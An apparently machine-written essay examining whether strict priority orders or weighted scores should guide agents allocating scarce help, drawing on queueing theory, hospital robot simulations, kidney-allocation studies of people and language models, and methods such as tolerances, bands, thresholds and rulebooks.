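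Strict priority does not shorten the average wait, which stays at 90 minutes. The two thirds of people who are urgent wait 22.5 minutes each, 67.5 minutes less than they would without it, while the less urgent third wait 225 minutes each, 135 minutes more. That may be a good exchange if the urgent cases would otherwise die, but the longer waits always fall on the less urgent people.

Less urgent cases also bear most of the extra waiting when demand increases. If the urgent load rises from 0.6 to 0.65, the mean wait rises from 22.5 to 27 minutes for urgent cases and from 225 to 543 minutes for less urgent ones. A less urgent case may well become urgent during a nine-hour wait. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, note that health services often have no automatic way to move such patients up the queue, and may rely on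 patients to come forward.

### Letting priority rise with waiting

One remedy is accumulating priority, which Leonard Kleinrock proposed in the 1960s. Each person's priority is the time they have waited multiplied by a rate that depends on their class, and the robot next helps the person with the highest priority. If urgent cases gain priority three times as fast, a person with a less urgent case who has waited 61 minutes goes ahead of a person with an urgent case who has waited 20. If everyone gains priority at the same rate, the rule becomes first come, first served, as *Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue* (2015) points out.

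Kleinrock's formulas give these mean waits for the same robot:

| Rule | Urgent | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 22.5 minutes | 225 minutes |
| Urgent cases gain priority 10 times as fast | 37 minutes | 196 minutes |
| Urgent cases gain priority 3 times as fast | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |
| First come, first served | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

A designer can also make less urgent people wait for a set time before their priority starts to rise. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) shows that this produces waits between those under accumulating priority and those under strict priority. With or without this delay, the rule is no longer lexicographic, because a long wait can compensate for lower urgency. Doctors may already work this way, since Oz and colleagues cite observations from emergency departments in which a patient's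 chance of being seen next rose faster as their wait approached the target.

Accumulating priority works badly when the robot is near capacity. Suppose the urgent load stays at 0.6 but the less urgent load rises to 0.39, so the robot is busy 99% of the time. Urgent cases wait 25 minutes on average under strict priority, but 561 minutes under accumulating priority if they gain priority three times as fast as the others. Oz and colleagues prove that, as the load approaches capacity, waits grow without limit for every class under accumulating priority, but only for the lowest class under strict priority.

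Their solution is to put the lowest class strictly last and let priority accumulate among the others. An agent could also use accumulating priority on quiet days and switch to strict priority during a surge. In a simulation by Oz and colleagues, such a switch brought the queues of higher-priority patients back down after a surge of low-priority arrivals. Both approaches protect urgent patients by leaving the least urgent to wait indefinitely during a surge. The model leaves out people who die or give up while waiting, so we can't tell from it how many lives either rule would save.

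### Delivery robots in a simulated hospital

Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated a hospital where people and robots share deliveries. The times and routes come from 33,079 real transport requests at the University Medical Center Freiburg, but Siwek and Świetlicka had to assume what each request carried, how urgent it was and when it was due. Human porters take waiting jobs in lexicographic order, by priority class, then deadline, then order of arrival.

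In the main scenario, 84% of requests are laboratory specimens, and all specimens are in the top class. Two requests picked at random would tie on priority about 73% of the time. Every specimen is due 25 minutes after the request, so sorting them by deadline is the same as sorting them by arrival. The three-part order therefore amounts to first come, first served for most requests.

When almost every request is in the top priority class, the requests that most need priority gain little from it. Without robots, 3.8% of urgent requests were late or never completed. When Siwek and Świetlicka varied the priorities so that only some specimens counted as urgent, that share fell to 0.24%, although overall lateness stayed at about 7%.

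Adding robots made the service slightly worse. The controller gave an urgent request to a robot when no porter was free, a robot was available, and the estimated journey would meet the deadline. With two robots, overall lateness rose from 6.6% to 7.0%, and urgent lateness from 3.8% to 4.6%. With four, urgent lateness reached 5.4%. Robots needed porters to load them, receive the goods and help with cleaning, and these tasks joined the same queue as the deliveries. Each decision to use a robot could therefore look sensible when the request arrived but still delay later requests.

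A second version of the model added the porters' and robots' journeys to each pickup. Across 24 scenarios, using the controller changed overall lateness by between −0.16 and +1.36 percentage points. The building had a much larger effect, and in one scenario without robots, increasing the number of lifts from two to four cut lateness from 55% to 3%. These experiments don't measure how much of the lateness came from the priority order, because they compare ways of using robots rather than ways of ordering the queue.

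### Who loses each time

A repeated rule can also disadvantage groups that its criteria don't mention. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, 2020), an early study, simulated a drone searching for disaster victims in Oxford. The drone must return to its base to recharge, and it uses census data to target densely populated areas. A thorough search around a base in the city centre finds many people, but most of them are young and healthy because students live there. Older people tend to live further out and further apart. A person's chance of being found was strongly correlated with their age and ethnicity, although the planner used neither.

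Brandão also looked for fairer routes. Bringing the ages of the people found closer to the city's age distribution meant finding fewer people in total, and no route in the simulation matched that distribution exactly. Some definitions of fairness left everyone worse off. For example, requiring equal numbers of men and women could mean finding fewer of both than matching their proportions in the population would.

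The drone did not follow a lexicographic rule, but such a rule can make this kind of disparity worse. Suppose an agent's estimates of urgency are accurate except in one district, where they are always 0.02 too low. If a resident and an outsider have equally urgent needs, the agent will always help the outsider first, however much more the resident would benefit. A weighted score would contain the same error, but a large enough benefit to the resident could outweigh it. A designer who knew about the problem could correct the estimates or reserve some places for the district.

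### Reaching the top category

A strict order also rewards anyone who can get into the top class. In the queue with loads of 0.6 and 0.3, a less urgent person who passes as urgent waits 22.5 minutes on average instead of 225. If urgent cases only gained priority three times as fast as less urgent ones, passing as urgent would still be worthwhile, but it would cut the average wait by 90 minutes, from 150 to 60, instead of by 202.5.

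When some people exaggerate their urgency, those who report honestly wait longer. If half of the less urgent people pass as urgent, the load in the top class rises to 0.75. Everyone in that class, including the really urgent, then waits 36 minutes, and the people still in the lower class wait 360 minutes. If all of the less urgent people pass as urgent, everyone waits 90 minutes, as under first come, first served. The really urgent then wait four times as long as they would if everyone reported honestly.

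This arithmetic shows how much a person could gain, but not how many people would try. Some criteria are much easier to influence than others. A casualty can exaggerate pain to a robot that asks about symptoms, but can hardly fake a missing pulse. Exaggeration matters most on the first criterion, because a false advantage there overrides every honest answer on the later criteria.

People at the bottom of the order can also leave the queue. Oz and colleagues describe a model in which patients join only if they think the service is worth the wait. If private treatment is available at a reasonable price, enough people eventually choose it to stop the public queue from growing, even when demand exceeds capacity. But only people who can pay have this option, so the longest waits fall on those who are both low in the order and too poor to go elsewhere.

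## Do people and language models choose in a fixed order?

People deciding whom to help often rank some criteria above others, but the evidence suggests that they seldom follow the ranking strictly. They ignore small differences, and some people add up points when a case is hard. Some language models have chosen more rigidly, for example by always preferring the younger of two patients. A lexicographic rule could explain such choices, but a weighted score can often produce exactly the same ones.

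### How to tell a strict order from a large weight

If an agent helps the more urgent person in every choice a researcher observes, it might be following a lexicographic rule with urgency first, or a weighted score that gives urgency a very large weight. Each choice sets only a lower limit on that weight. Helping A rather than B, for example, shows that urgency counts more than 68 times as much as benefit. A smaller lead in urgency would give a higher limit, but no finite set of choices can rule out every finite weight. However, a single deliberate choice to help the less urgent person would show that the agent isn't following a lexicographic rule with urgency first.

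A good test therefore compares an option that is slightly better on the top criterion with one that is much better on the lower ones. Many experiments instead use criteria with two levels that are far apart, such as 30 and 70 years old. With three such criteria, a score that gives them 51, 30 and 19 points always leads to the same choices as a lexicographic rule, although the first criterion has just over half the total weight.

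Researchers can also lower the probability of the outcome that matters most. A robot with finite weights will eventually stop going to the site with a remote chance of mortal danger, whereas a robot that compares expected values level by level never will. But a robot that still goes there at the lowest probability tested might stop at a lower one.

A chooser may also follow a fixed order but ignore small differences. Like a weighted score, this rule sometimes helps the less urgent person, so a single choice of that kind doesn't show which rule the chooser follows. The point at which the chooser switches from one person to the other can distinguish the rules. The table compares a score in which urgency counts ten times as much as benefit with a fixed order that treats urgency leads of up to 0.04 (its tolerance) as ties.

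| Less urgent person's lead in benefit | Weighted score ignores urgency leads below | Fixed order ignores urgency leads up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The switching point rises with the difference in benefit under the weighted score but stays the same under the fixed order. Finding the switching point takes many choices by the same person or model, with criteria that vary in small steps.

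### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee and chose between patients in three pairs. The patients differed in expected years of life gained, number of dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and number of serious crimes committed. The researchers tailored the first pair to each participant, so that two criteria the participant considered relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and 14 of the 20 participants chose patient A in one and 12 in the other.

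Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the values they saw. Three considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One of the three also dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small and decided based on a five-year difference in life expectancy.

Some participants described something close to a lexicographic rule. One put years of life first and would consider dependants only if the patients were "close" on that criterion. This is looser than a strict lexicographic rule, under which even a very small lead in years of life would settle the choice. Eight participants explained a difficult decision by citing a single prominent criterion, often after dismissing several others.

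Four participants gave each patient points instead, including the one who put years of life first. Another of the four used the most important criterion to break ties, a role usually given to minor criteria. A third valued time on the waiting list but said that a new patient with one year to live should come before someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less.

The third pair gives some evidence beyond these explanations. Patient A would gain 10 years of life and had a dependant, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. The 12 participants who chose A cannot have put expected years strictly first. They may have given dependants more weight, or treated 10 years as enough. One participant reasoned that 10 years could be the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult.

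Keswani and colleagues also asked participants how well five descriptions matched their own way of deciding. Most rated if-then rules and weights highest. Many thought weights fitted best, but they could say only which criteria weighed more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The interviews show that people use several methods, but 20 people judging three pairs each are too few to show how common each method is.

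### How well rule-like models predict

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) builds these habits into a model that learns from a person's repeated choices. The model first edits each criterion, for instance by ignoring it, applying a threshold or making each additional year count for less. It then compares the edited values. It can count how many criteria favour each patient (tallying), turn the difference in total score into a probability, or choose by the most prominent criterion on which the edited values still differ.

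Choosing by the most prominent criterion is a lexicographic rule applied to edited values. If a person considers only whether a patient has dependants, a patient with one child ties with a patient with three, and the next criterion decides. The model can represent both this rule and a weighted score, and it learns each person's thresholds separately, so this study comes closer than the others here to a test that could distinguish the two. But the test still depends on whether the choices include small enough differences on the top criterion.

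Cousins and colleagues report that their models predict simulated and real kidney decisions as well as earlier approaches or better. This doesn't show that people follow rules rather than weights. Their approach includes logistic regression, a standard weighted model, as a special case, so it can always fit a given set of choices at least as well as logistic regression can. Better predictions could also come from letting each extra year of life count for less than the one before, which doesn't involve a fixed order.

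In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between kidney patients. They fitted models to each person's first 30 choices and tested them on the other 10, or 1,320 choices in all. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of if-then questions, predicted 77.6% correctly. A small neural network, which can combine the criteria in more complex ways, predicted 76.6%. In a version where people could also flip a coin, the tree was right 64.4% of the time and the network 66.6%.

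These margins are too small to favour either method, since one percentage point is about 13 of the 1,320 choices. The network is also more flexible than a plain weighted score, so the comparison doesn't directly test a fixed order against fixed weights. Because each model pooled everyone's choices, neither can show which rule any one person used.

### Disadvantage, blame and rescue robots

*Fewer but Poorer* describes studies in which many participants chose to help disadvantaged people even though this saved fewer lives. Those participants cannot have given strict priority to the number of lives saved. They may not have given strict priority to disadvantage either, because they might have chosen differently if the difference in lives saved had been larger. Researchers could look for the point where participants switch by increasing that difference one step at a time.

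People also care about who caused an emergency, including when a robot does the rescuing. In *Innocence over Utilitarianism*, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with 3,752 participants and a web survey of about 19,000 people. When a robot could save either one innocent accident victim or two people who had caused the accident, participants judged it more favourably if it saved the innocent person. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame, they preferred the robot to save two.

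A lexicographic rule that puts innocence first and numbers second would produce both results. A weighted score that counts an innocent life as worth slightly more than two culpable ones would also produce them. Comparing one innocent person with three, ten or a hundred culpable people would help distinguish these explanations, because under any finite weight, enough culpable people would outweigh the innocent one. The results are still evidence against the assumption that people always want a rescue robot to save as many lives as possible.

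### Language models that let one criterion dominate

Dickerson and colleagues also tested nine language models on kidney decisions: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All were released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

In the first experiment, each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. The patients in the questions differed in age, number of dependants and drinks per day. GPT-4o's usual answers fit a strict order that puts younger patients first, then those with more dependants, then lighter drinkers. But they also fit a weighted score that gives one point for each year younger, five for each extra dependant and two for each drink fewer.

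The question that came closest to distinguishing a strict order from the score involved a 32-year-old with two dependants and an 18-year-old with none. GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old, who ranks first under both the strict order and the score (14 points to 10). A choice between a 32-year-old with two dependants and a 31-year-old with none would have been more informative, because the strict order favours the 31-year-old and the score favours the 32-year-old (10 points to 1).

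GPT-4o's answers also depended on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. At two other temperatures, it chose the heavier drinker in one pair and the patient with fewer dependants in another, although the patients in each pair were otherwise identical. Neither the strict order nor the score explains those answers.

A second experiment used eight patient profiles, one for every combination of three criteria. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Dickerson and colleagues ran each model 30 times on all 28 possible pairs and compared the results with the choices of 289 people.

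Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Dickerson and colleagues compare this to lexicographic ordering, but the experiment can't distinguish such an ordering from a score that gives the dominant criterion just over half the total weight.

The apparent order was also unstable. GPT-4o generally put drinking ahead of age in this experiment, but in the first it had preferred a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day to a 90-year-old who had none. When the researchers removed earlier questions from the conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put age first. With those questions removed, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient was labelled "Patient A" when a young heavy drinker was compared with an old light drinker in the same state of health. A designer who inferred a model's priorities from one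 form of the test could easily mispredict its choices in another.

The human participants looked more flexible. As a group they put age ahead of drinking, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. That looks like compensation, with two lesser criteria together outweighing the most important one. However, a group can show this pattern even if every member follows a strict order. Suppose there are three kinds of people:

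| Order each person follows | Share of people | Young heavy drinker or old light drinker, both healthy | Young heavy drinker with cancer or healthy old light drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age first | 40% | young | young |
| Drinking first | 30% | old | old |
| Health first, then age | 30% | young | old |
| Majority choice | | young (70%) | old (60%) |

In this example, no individual lets one criterion make up for another, but the majority choices show such trade-offs. Comparing 289 people with a single model therefore doesn't prove that individuals are more flexible than the model. Showing that would require analyzing each person's 28 choices separately.

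In another set of cases, the models closely matched people when one patient was better on every criterion, but often differed from the human majority when the criteria conflicted. In the models' choices, having dependants or lighter drinking often did not make up for serious crimes, though it could in people's choices. The models also gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

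### When models decide and when they draw lots

The models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* chose much more uniformly than people did. Across the 14 questions, people went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time, while the models in the same comparison did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people. Rewording the option, for example as "both patients are too similar", made little difference overall.

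Training on human choices made four smaller models flip a coin more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice. The models also failed to flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped one.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found the opposite tendency in a different kind of case. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 versions in all. The models were released between December 2024 and April 2026 and included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two DeepSeek-V4 models, Llama 4 Scout and the oldest, Llama 3.3 70B. In each kidney case, the patients were alike except that patient B had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking that might have contributed to the disease.

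In an earlier study with human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to patient A, who had no such history, 3.2% chose patient B, and the rest preferred a random choice. The models chose randomly 82.6% of the time, even though they held patient B about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5 in a related set of cases. But the models agreed much more strongly that deciding by past behaviour would be unfair, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

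Llama 4 Scout almost always chose patient A and never chose randomly, while GPT-5.4 mini chose patient B in about 20% of cases. Overall, the models' rate of choosing A fell from 24.2% when B knew about the health risk to 7.5% when B had no access to information about it. Human choices changed only slightly.

Hosseini and colleagues explain that these models draw lots because the only difference in the newer cases was one that most of the models did not use. The older models almost never drew lots because the patients in *Who Gets the Kidney?* differed in age, health or other facts that many people consider relevant, which gave the models a basis for choosing. In a test of five models, changing "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" reduced the share of random choices only from 79.3% to 73.5%.

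The models that randomized did not use past behaviour even as a tiebreaker. If they had, they would have chosen patient A every time, because the patients tied on everything else. This is close to the policy Jølstad and Gustavsson recommend, in which a factor that doesn't belong among the main criteria should not settle ties either. The human choice of patient A is harder to interpret, because a person would choose A whether they gave past behaviour a small weight, used it only as a tiebreaker, or put it above everything else.

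### Rare diseases and changing priorities

Language models can also rank principles, such as fairness and patient choice, rather than facts about patients. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 208 cases in which two such principles supported different treatments or allocations. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and the newest were from August 2025. They had to answer A or B, so they could not express indecision. The study had no human comparison group.

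The models chose options that represented justice, meaning the fair use of scarce resources, more often than any others. Depending on the model, they chose such an option in 57% to 70% of the cases where one was available. A model that gave justice strict priority would have chosen it every time. If Zhao and colleagues labelled the options correctly, none of the 11 models followed a lexicographic rule with justice on top.

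Among the justice options, the models most often chose those based on equal distribution. In this study, equality mainly concerned whether very expensive treatments use too large a share of a limited budget. The cases set justice against other principles and did not directly compare equality with need, so they can't show which of the two a model would rank higher.

The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. Among the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected a patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. A model may therefore use different priorities in different settings, in which case no single order would describe it well. But Zhao and colleagues compared different cases instead of changing only the decision-maker in the same case. Committees tend to decide questions about budgets and shared resources,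 so the difference may come partly from the type of case.

### What a designer can learn from these choices

A designer can use these findings to check claims about what people want. The interviews suggest that many people disregard small differences even on criteria they consider important, which weakens the case for defending a strict order on the ground that people choose that way. Sundvall and colleagues found that the public often expects a rescue robot to do something other than save the most lives, so public expectations don't consistently support programming one only for that goal.

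How people choose doesn't settle how an agent should choose. Most people in the study used by Hosseini and colleagues would give a kidney to the patient without a history of harmful behaviour. If that policy is unfair, a model that doesn't follow it chooses better. Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus on the question, so the difference between people and models doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong.

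People's judgements about cases can still count as evidence in ethics. When nearly everyone is uncomfortable with helping A before B, that is a reason to doubt a rule that requires it. Such evidence is stronger when people would stand by their judgement after thinking it over. In the kidney interviews, four of the 20 participants changed their minds while explaining their reasons about whether a criterion was relevant, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, so their first answers would have been a weak basis for a permanent rule.

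People also form some habits because choosing is difficult. One participant, unable to decide between two patients, went by the number of years each would gain. An agent that can compare six criteria at once doesn't need that shortcut, and copying it could mean ignoring facts the participant would have wanted to consider. Several participants hoped AI would be more objective than they were, for example because they worried that being parents made them favour patients with dependants. Most thought AI could help allocate kidneys, but 17 of the 20 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

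The language-model results are more useful for predicting what an agent will do than for deciding what it should do. A designer who wants a model to follow a particular order can test it on cases where one patient is only slightly ahead on the top criterion, swap the patients' labels, and repeat the questions with and without the earlier conversation. If the choices change when only the labels or the conversation change, the model isn't reliably following the order, even if it can list the criteria in the right order.

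## Can tolerances, bands or flexible orders repair the rule?

Many people ignore small differences, even on the criterion they care about most. A designer can make an agent do the same and keep the rest of the priority order. There are several ways to do this, and most let the agent help B instead of A, but they have drawbacks.

### Tolerance and the cycle it creates

With a tolerance of 0.05 on urgency, the agent treats A's lead of 0.01 over B as a tie. It then compares them on benefit and helps B. A tolerance also stops the agent from acting on leads that may only be measurement error.

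But a tolerance can produce contradictory preferences among three people. Suppose the agent can help one of these:

| Person | Urgency | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.73 | 0.50 |

D and E differ by 0.04 on urgency, which is within the tolerance, so the agent prefers E, who would benefit more. E and F also differ by 0.04, so it prefers F to E. But D and F differ by 0.08, which exceeds the tolerance, so the agent ranks them by urgency and prefers D to F.

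Whoever the agent helps, there is someone it would rather help. If it compares two people and then compares the winner with the third person, the result depends on which pair it compares first. Starting with D and E leads to F, starting with E and F leads to D, and starting with D and F leads to E. An agent that reconsiders on the way could do even worse. It could set out for D, turn towards E, then towards F, then back towards D, and never reach anyone.

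The psychologist R. Duncan Luce analysed ties of this kind in 1956. He imagined a row of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. With a tolerance of t, x ranks above y on a criterion only if

value of x − value of y > t.

A semiorder on a single criterion never produces a cycle of preferences, because each value would have to be higher than the next all the way round. But two options can each tie with a third without tying with each other. A lexicographic semiorder compares options on one criterion at a time and moves to the next criterion only after a tie. In the example, the rule ranks D against E and E against F by benefit, but D against F by urgency, which produces the cycle.

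Amos Tversky tested whether people choose this way in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in equal steps while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chance as the shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Someone who puts the chance of winning first, but with a tolerance for small differences, would choose the larger prize between neighbours and the better chance between the first gamble and the last. Several participants showed this cycle. Tversky found similar cycles when people chose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills.

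These experiments are better evidence that people can choose in cycles than that they often do. For the gambling experiment, Tversky selected eight of 18 students because they had shown signs of cyclic choice in an earlier session. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight. An agent that applies a tolerance exactly, however, will have a cycle of preferences whenever it meets three people like D, E and F.

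### Measuring from the most urgent person

A designer can avoid the cycle by measuring the tolerance from the most urgent person present. The agent shortlists everyone within 0.05 of the highest urgency, then picks the person on the shortlist who would benefit most. Among D, E and F, the highest urgency is 0.81, so the shortlist includes D and E but not F. The agent helps E, whatever order it considers the three in.

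The choice between E and F now depends on a third person, D. If another robot rescues D first, the highest remaining urgency falls to 0.77 and F comes back into range. The agent then helps F instead of E, although neither E's nor F's situation has changed.

Tolerances do less harm when an agent uses them to shorten a list of options before something else makes the choice. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses them in a route planner for robots. The number of routes worth considering can grow exponentially with the size of the map, so the planner keeps one route to represent others of similar cost. This made the search up to about 100 times faster.

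The test for whether one route can stand in for another is much too loose to rank the routes. In an example from Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues' paper, where lower scores are better, route x scores 1.9, 2 and 2 on three rules, and route y scores 1 on each. With a tolerance of 100%, either can stand in for the other, although y is better on every rule. Route x could stand in for y even if it scored 1,000 on the second rule, because its score on the top rule is within the tolerance. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues acknowledge that the routes on the shortened list need not be close to the best.

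### Bands

A band is a fixed interval of a scale within which all values count as equal. Bands prevent cycles because everyone in a band ties with everyone else in it. With a cut at 0.80, D is in the upper band and E and F are in the lower one, so the ranking is D, F, E. A and B are both in the upper band, so the agent helps B.

The original problem of A and B recurs at the cutoff between bands, 0.01 lower on the urgency scale. Someone with an urgency of 0.80 and a benefit of 0.02 goes before someone with an urgency of 0.79 and a benefit of 0.70.

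Bands make it rarer for a small difference in urgency to decide whom the agent helps. Under the strict rule, a difference of 0.01 decides every time. If all levels of urgency are equally common and each band is 0.10 wide, two people who differ by 0.01 are in different bands one time in ten. Doubling the width of the bands would reduce this to one in 20, but the agent would then ignore some differences of almost 0.20.

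No choice of cuts removes the problem completely. Suppose a rule treated two people as tied whenever their urgency differed by 0.01 or less, and its ties carried over, so that if A tied with B and B with C, then A tied with C. Someone at 0.81 would tie with someone at 0.80, who would tie with someone at 0.79, and so on down to zero, until everyone was tied. A rule whose ties carry over must therefore either ignore urgency or separate some people whose urgency is almost identical.

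A designer can still choose which people a cutoff affects by choosing where to place it. A cutoff affects fewer patients if few of them fall near it, and it is easier to defend at a point where the right treatment changes than at a round number. Many scales have no such point, which is one reason organ allocation in the United States has begun to replace categories with scores.

### Thresholds and slack

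An agent can also secure enough of the first criterion and then do as well as possible on the next. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rule that gives every criterion except the last a threshold, beyond which more makes no difference. If an option has the value uᵢ on criterion i and the threshold is τᵢ, the agent uses

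min(uᵢ, τᵢ)

instead of uᵢ and compares the options lexicographically. This cannot produce a cycle, because it is the ordinary lexicographic rule with some of the numbers capped.

Suppose a robot compares routes first by the probability of reaching a casualty in time, with a threshold of 0.95, and then by how many other people it can help on the way. Routes with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.99 tie, so it takes the one that helps more people. But below the threshold, the rule still ranks routes strictly by probability. If the only two routes have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.61, the robot takes the first, even if it could help ten more people on the second. In a disaster, the robot may seldom have an option that reaches a high threshold.

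Slack is measured from the best option available, just as the tolerance is measured from the most urgent person. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller who sets a threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes, while one who allows slack wants to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible journey. With a slack of 0.05, the robot could choose the route whose probability is 0.61. But if a road reopened and offered a probability of 0.67, the first route would no longer qualify, because it would be more than 0.05 below the best.

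### Learning with thresholds

Programs can learn to follow such orders through reinforcement learning, in which they try out actions and receive numerical rewards. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward that each action will bring in each situation. Gábor and colleagues adapted it to ranked objectives with thresholds, and Li and Czarnecki's *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the idea to self-driving cars. The program chooses an action as follows:

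1. It caps its estimates for the first objective at the threshold.
2. It keeps the actions with the highest capped estimate.
3. It repeats both steps for each later objective, using only the actions that remain.

This method has several known failures. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. Tercan and Prabhu point out that this equation doesn't hold once objectives have an order and thresholds, so the program isn't guaranteed to learn the best behaviour.

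The program also ignores rewards it has already received. Suppose a robot must treat at least ten critical casualties and should otherwise save its battery. After treating eight, it needs only two more, but it still judges each action by whether ten more treatments will follow, so it wastes power. A designer could add the number already treated to the robot's description of its situation, but the robot would then have many more situations to learn about.

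Tercan and Prabhu found a further failure in a common type of task, in which the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route. Existing versions of the method may never reach the goal. For example, a robot that checked only whether the goal was still within reach could stand still forever if that were the safest action, because standing still would pass the check at every step.

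Slack raises another problem when an agent makes many decisions. Wray and colleagues introduced it for lexicographic Markov decision processes, which model tasks with ranked objectives where each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. They proved that their method finds the behaviour the designer wants if the slack is small enough, but according to Tercan and Prabhu, slack that small usually gives the lower objectives little influence.

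Small losses at each step can add up. If a robot may lose one minute at each of 100 decisions, it could arrive 100 minutes late. To guarantee a delay of no more than ten minutes, the designer would have to limit the loss to six seconds per decision. Pineda and colleagues argued that a designer can exceed that limit and still get useful results, but without the guarantee.

Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the program's behaviour directly, in a direction that improves the most important unmet objective while preserving those above it. They also describe a simpler approach, in which the designer checks whether the program can meet the first threshold, then the first two together, and so on until a check fails. Each check is a standard planning problem with constraints, but a long list of objectives may need many checks.

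### A rescue robot that keeps its assignment

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated a rescue robot that secures one goal before it pursues others. The robot moves on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, can carry two at a time, and must reach each victim within 45 time units. A user assigns it one victim, and it may notice others within five cells. Some areas are hazard zones, which a rule forbids it to enter.

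The researchers tested five versions of the robot on the same 1,000 maps. The "dutiful" version picks up a second victim only if the victim is outside the hazard zones, the pickup raises a score based mainly on people saved and lost, and the robot can still reach the assigned victim in time. The last condition works like a threshold. It allows a detour whenever the robot has time to spare, whereas a requirement to reach the assigned victim as early as possible would never allow one.

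These are the results when hazard zones did not slow the robot down:

| Version | Makes detours for others | Avoids hazard zones | Checks that the assigned rescue is still possible | Rescued the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

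The dutiful version also saved more people in total than the utilitarian-deontic version, with an average of 1.54 against 1.36. However, this comparison may overstate the dutiful version's advantage. The two utilitarian versions decide whether to make a detour by comparing the score before a pickup with the score just after it, without checking whether the detour will make them too late for the assigned victim. A version that planned its whole route to save as many people as possible might do as well without any special duty to the assigned victim.

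The deontic and amoral versions differ only in whether they avoid hazard zones, and this avoidance made the deontic version fail to save the assigned victim on about 19% of the maps. The amoral version never failed. When each move into a hazard zone took an extra five units of time, the amoral version saved the assigned victim on 72.6% of the maps, because the shorter route through the hazards was often slower. The deontic version did so on 81.3% and the dutiful version on 81.2%.

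In the simulation, the robot can work out whether it will arrive in time. In a real disaster it could only estimate the probability of arriving in time, so a designer would need to decide how much risk to the assigned victim is acceptable. If the robot could make several detours, small risks could add up, as they did across the ten sites. The simulation avoids this by allowing the dutiful version only one detour.

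### Rulebooks

A designer can also leave some pairs of rules unranked, as in a rulebook, a format developed for self-driving cars and other robots. In Wongpiromsarn (2026), *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, option x is at least as good as option y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x does better. If every pair of rules is ranked, this is the lexicographic rule. Otherwise, some options are not comparable, but the preferences still never form a cycle.

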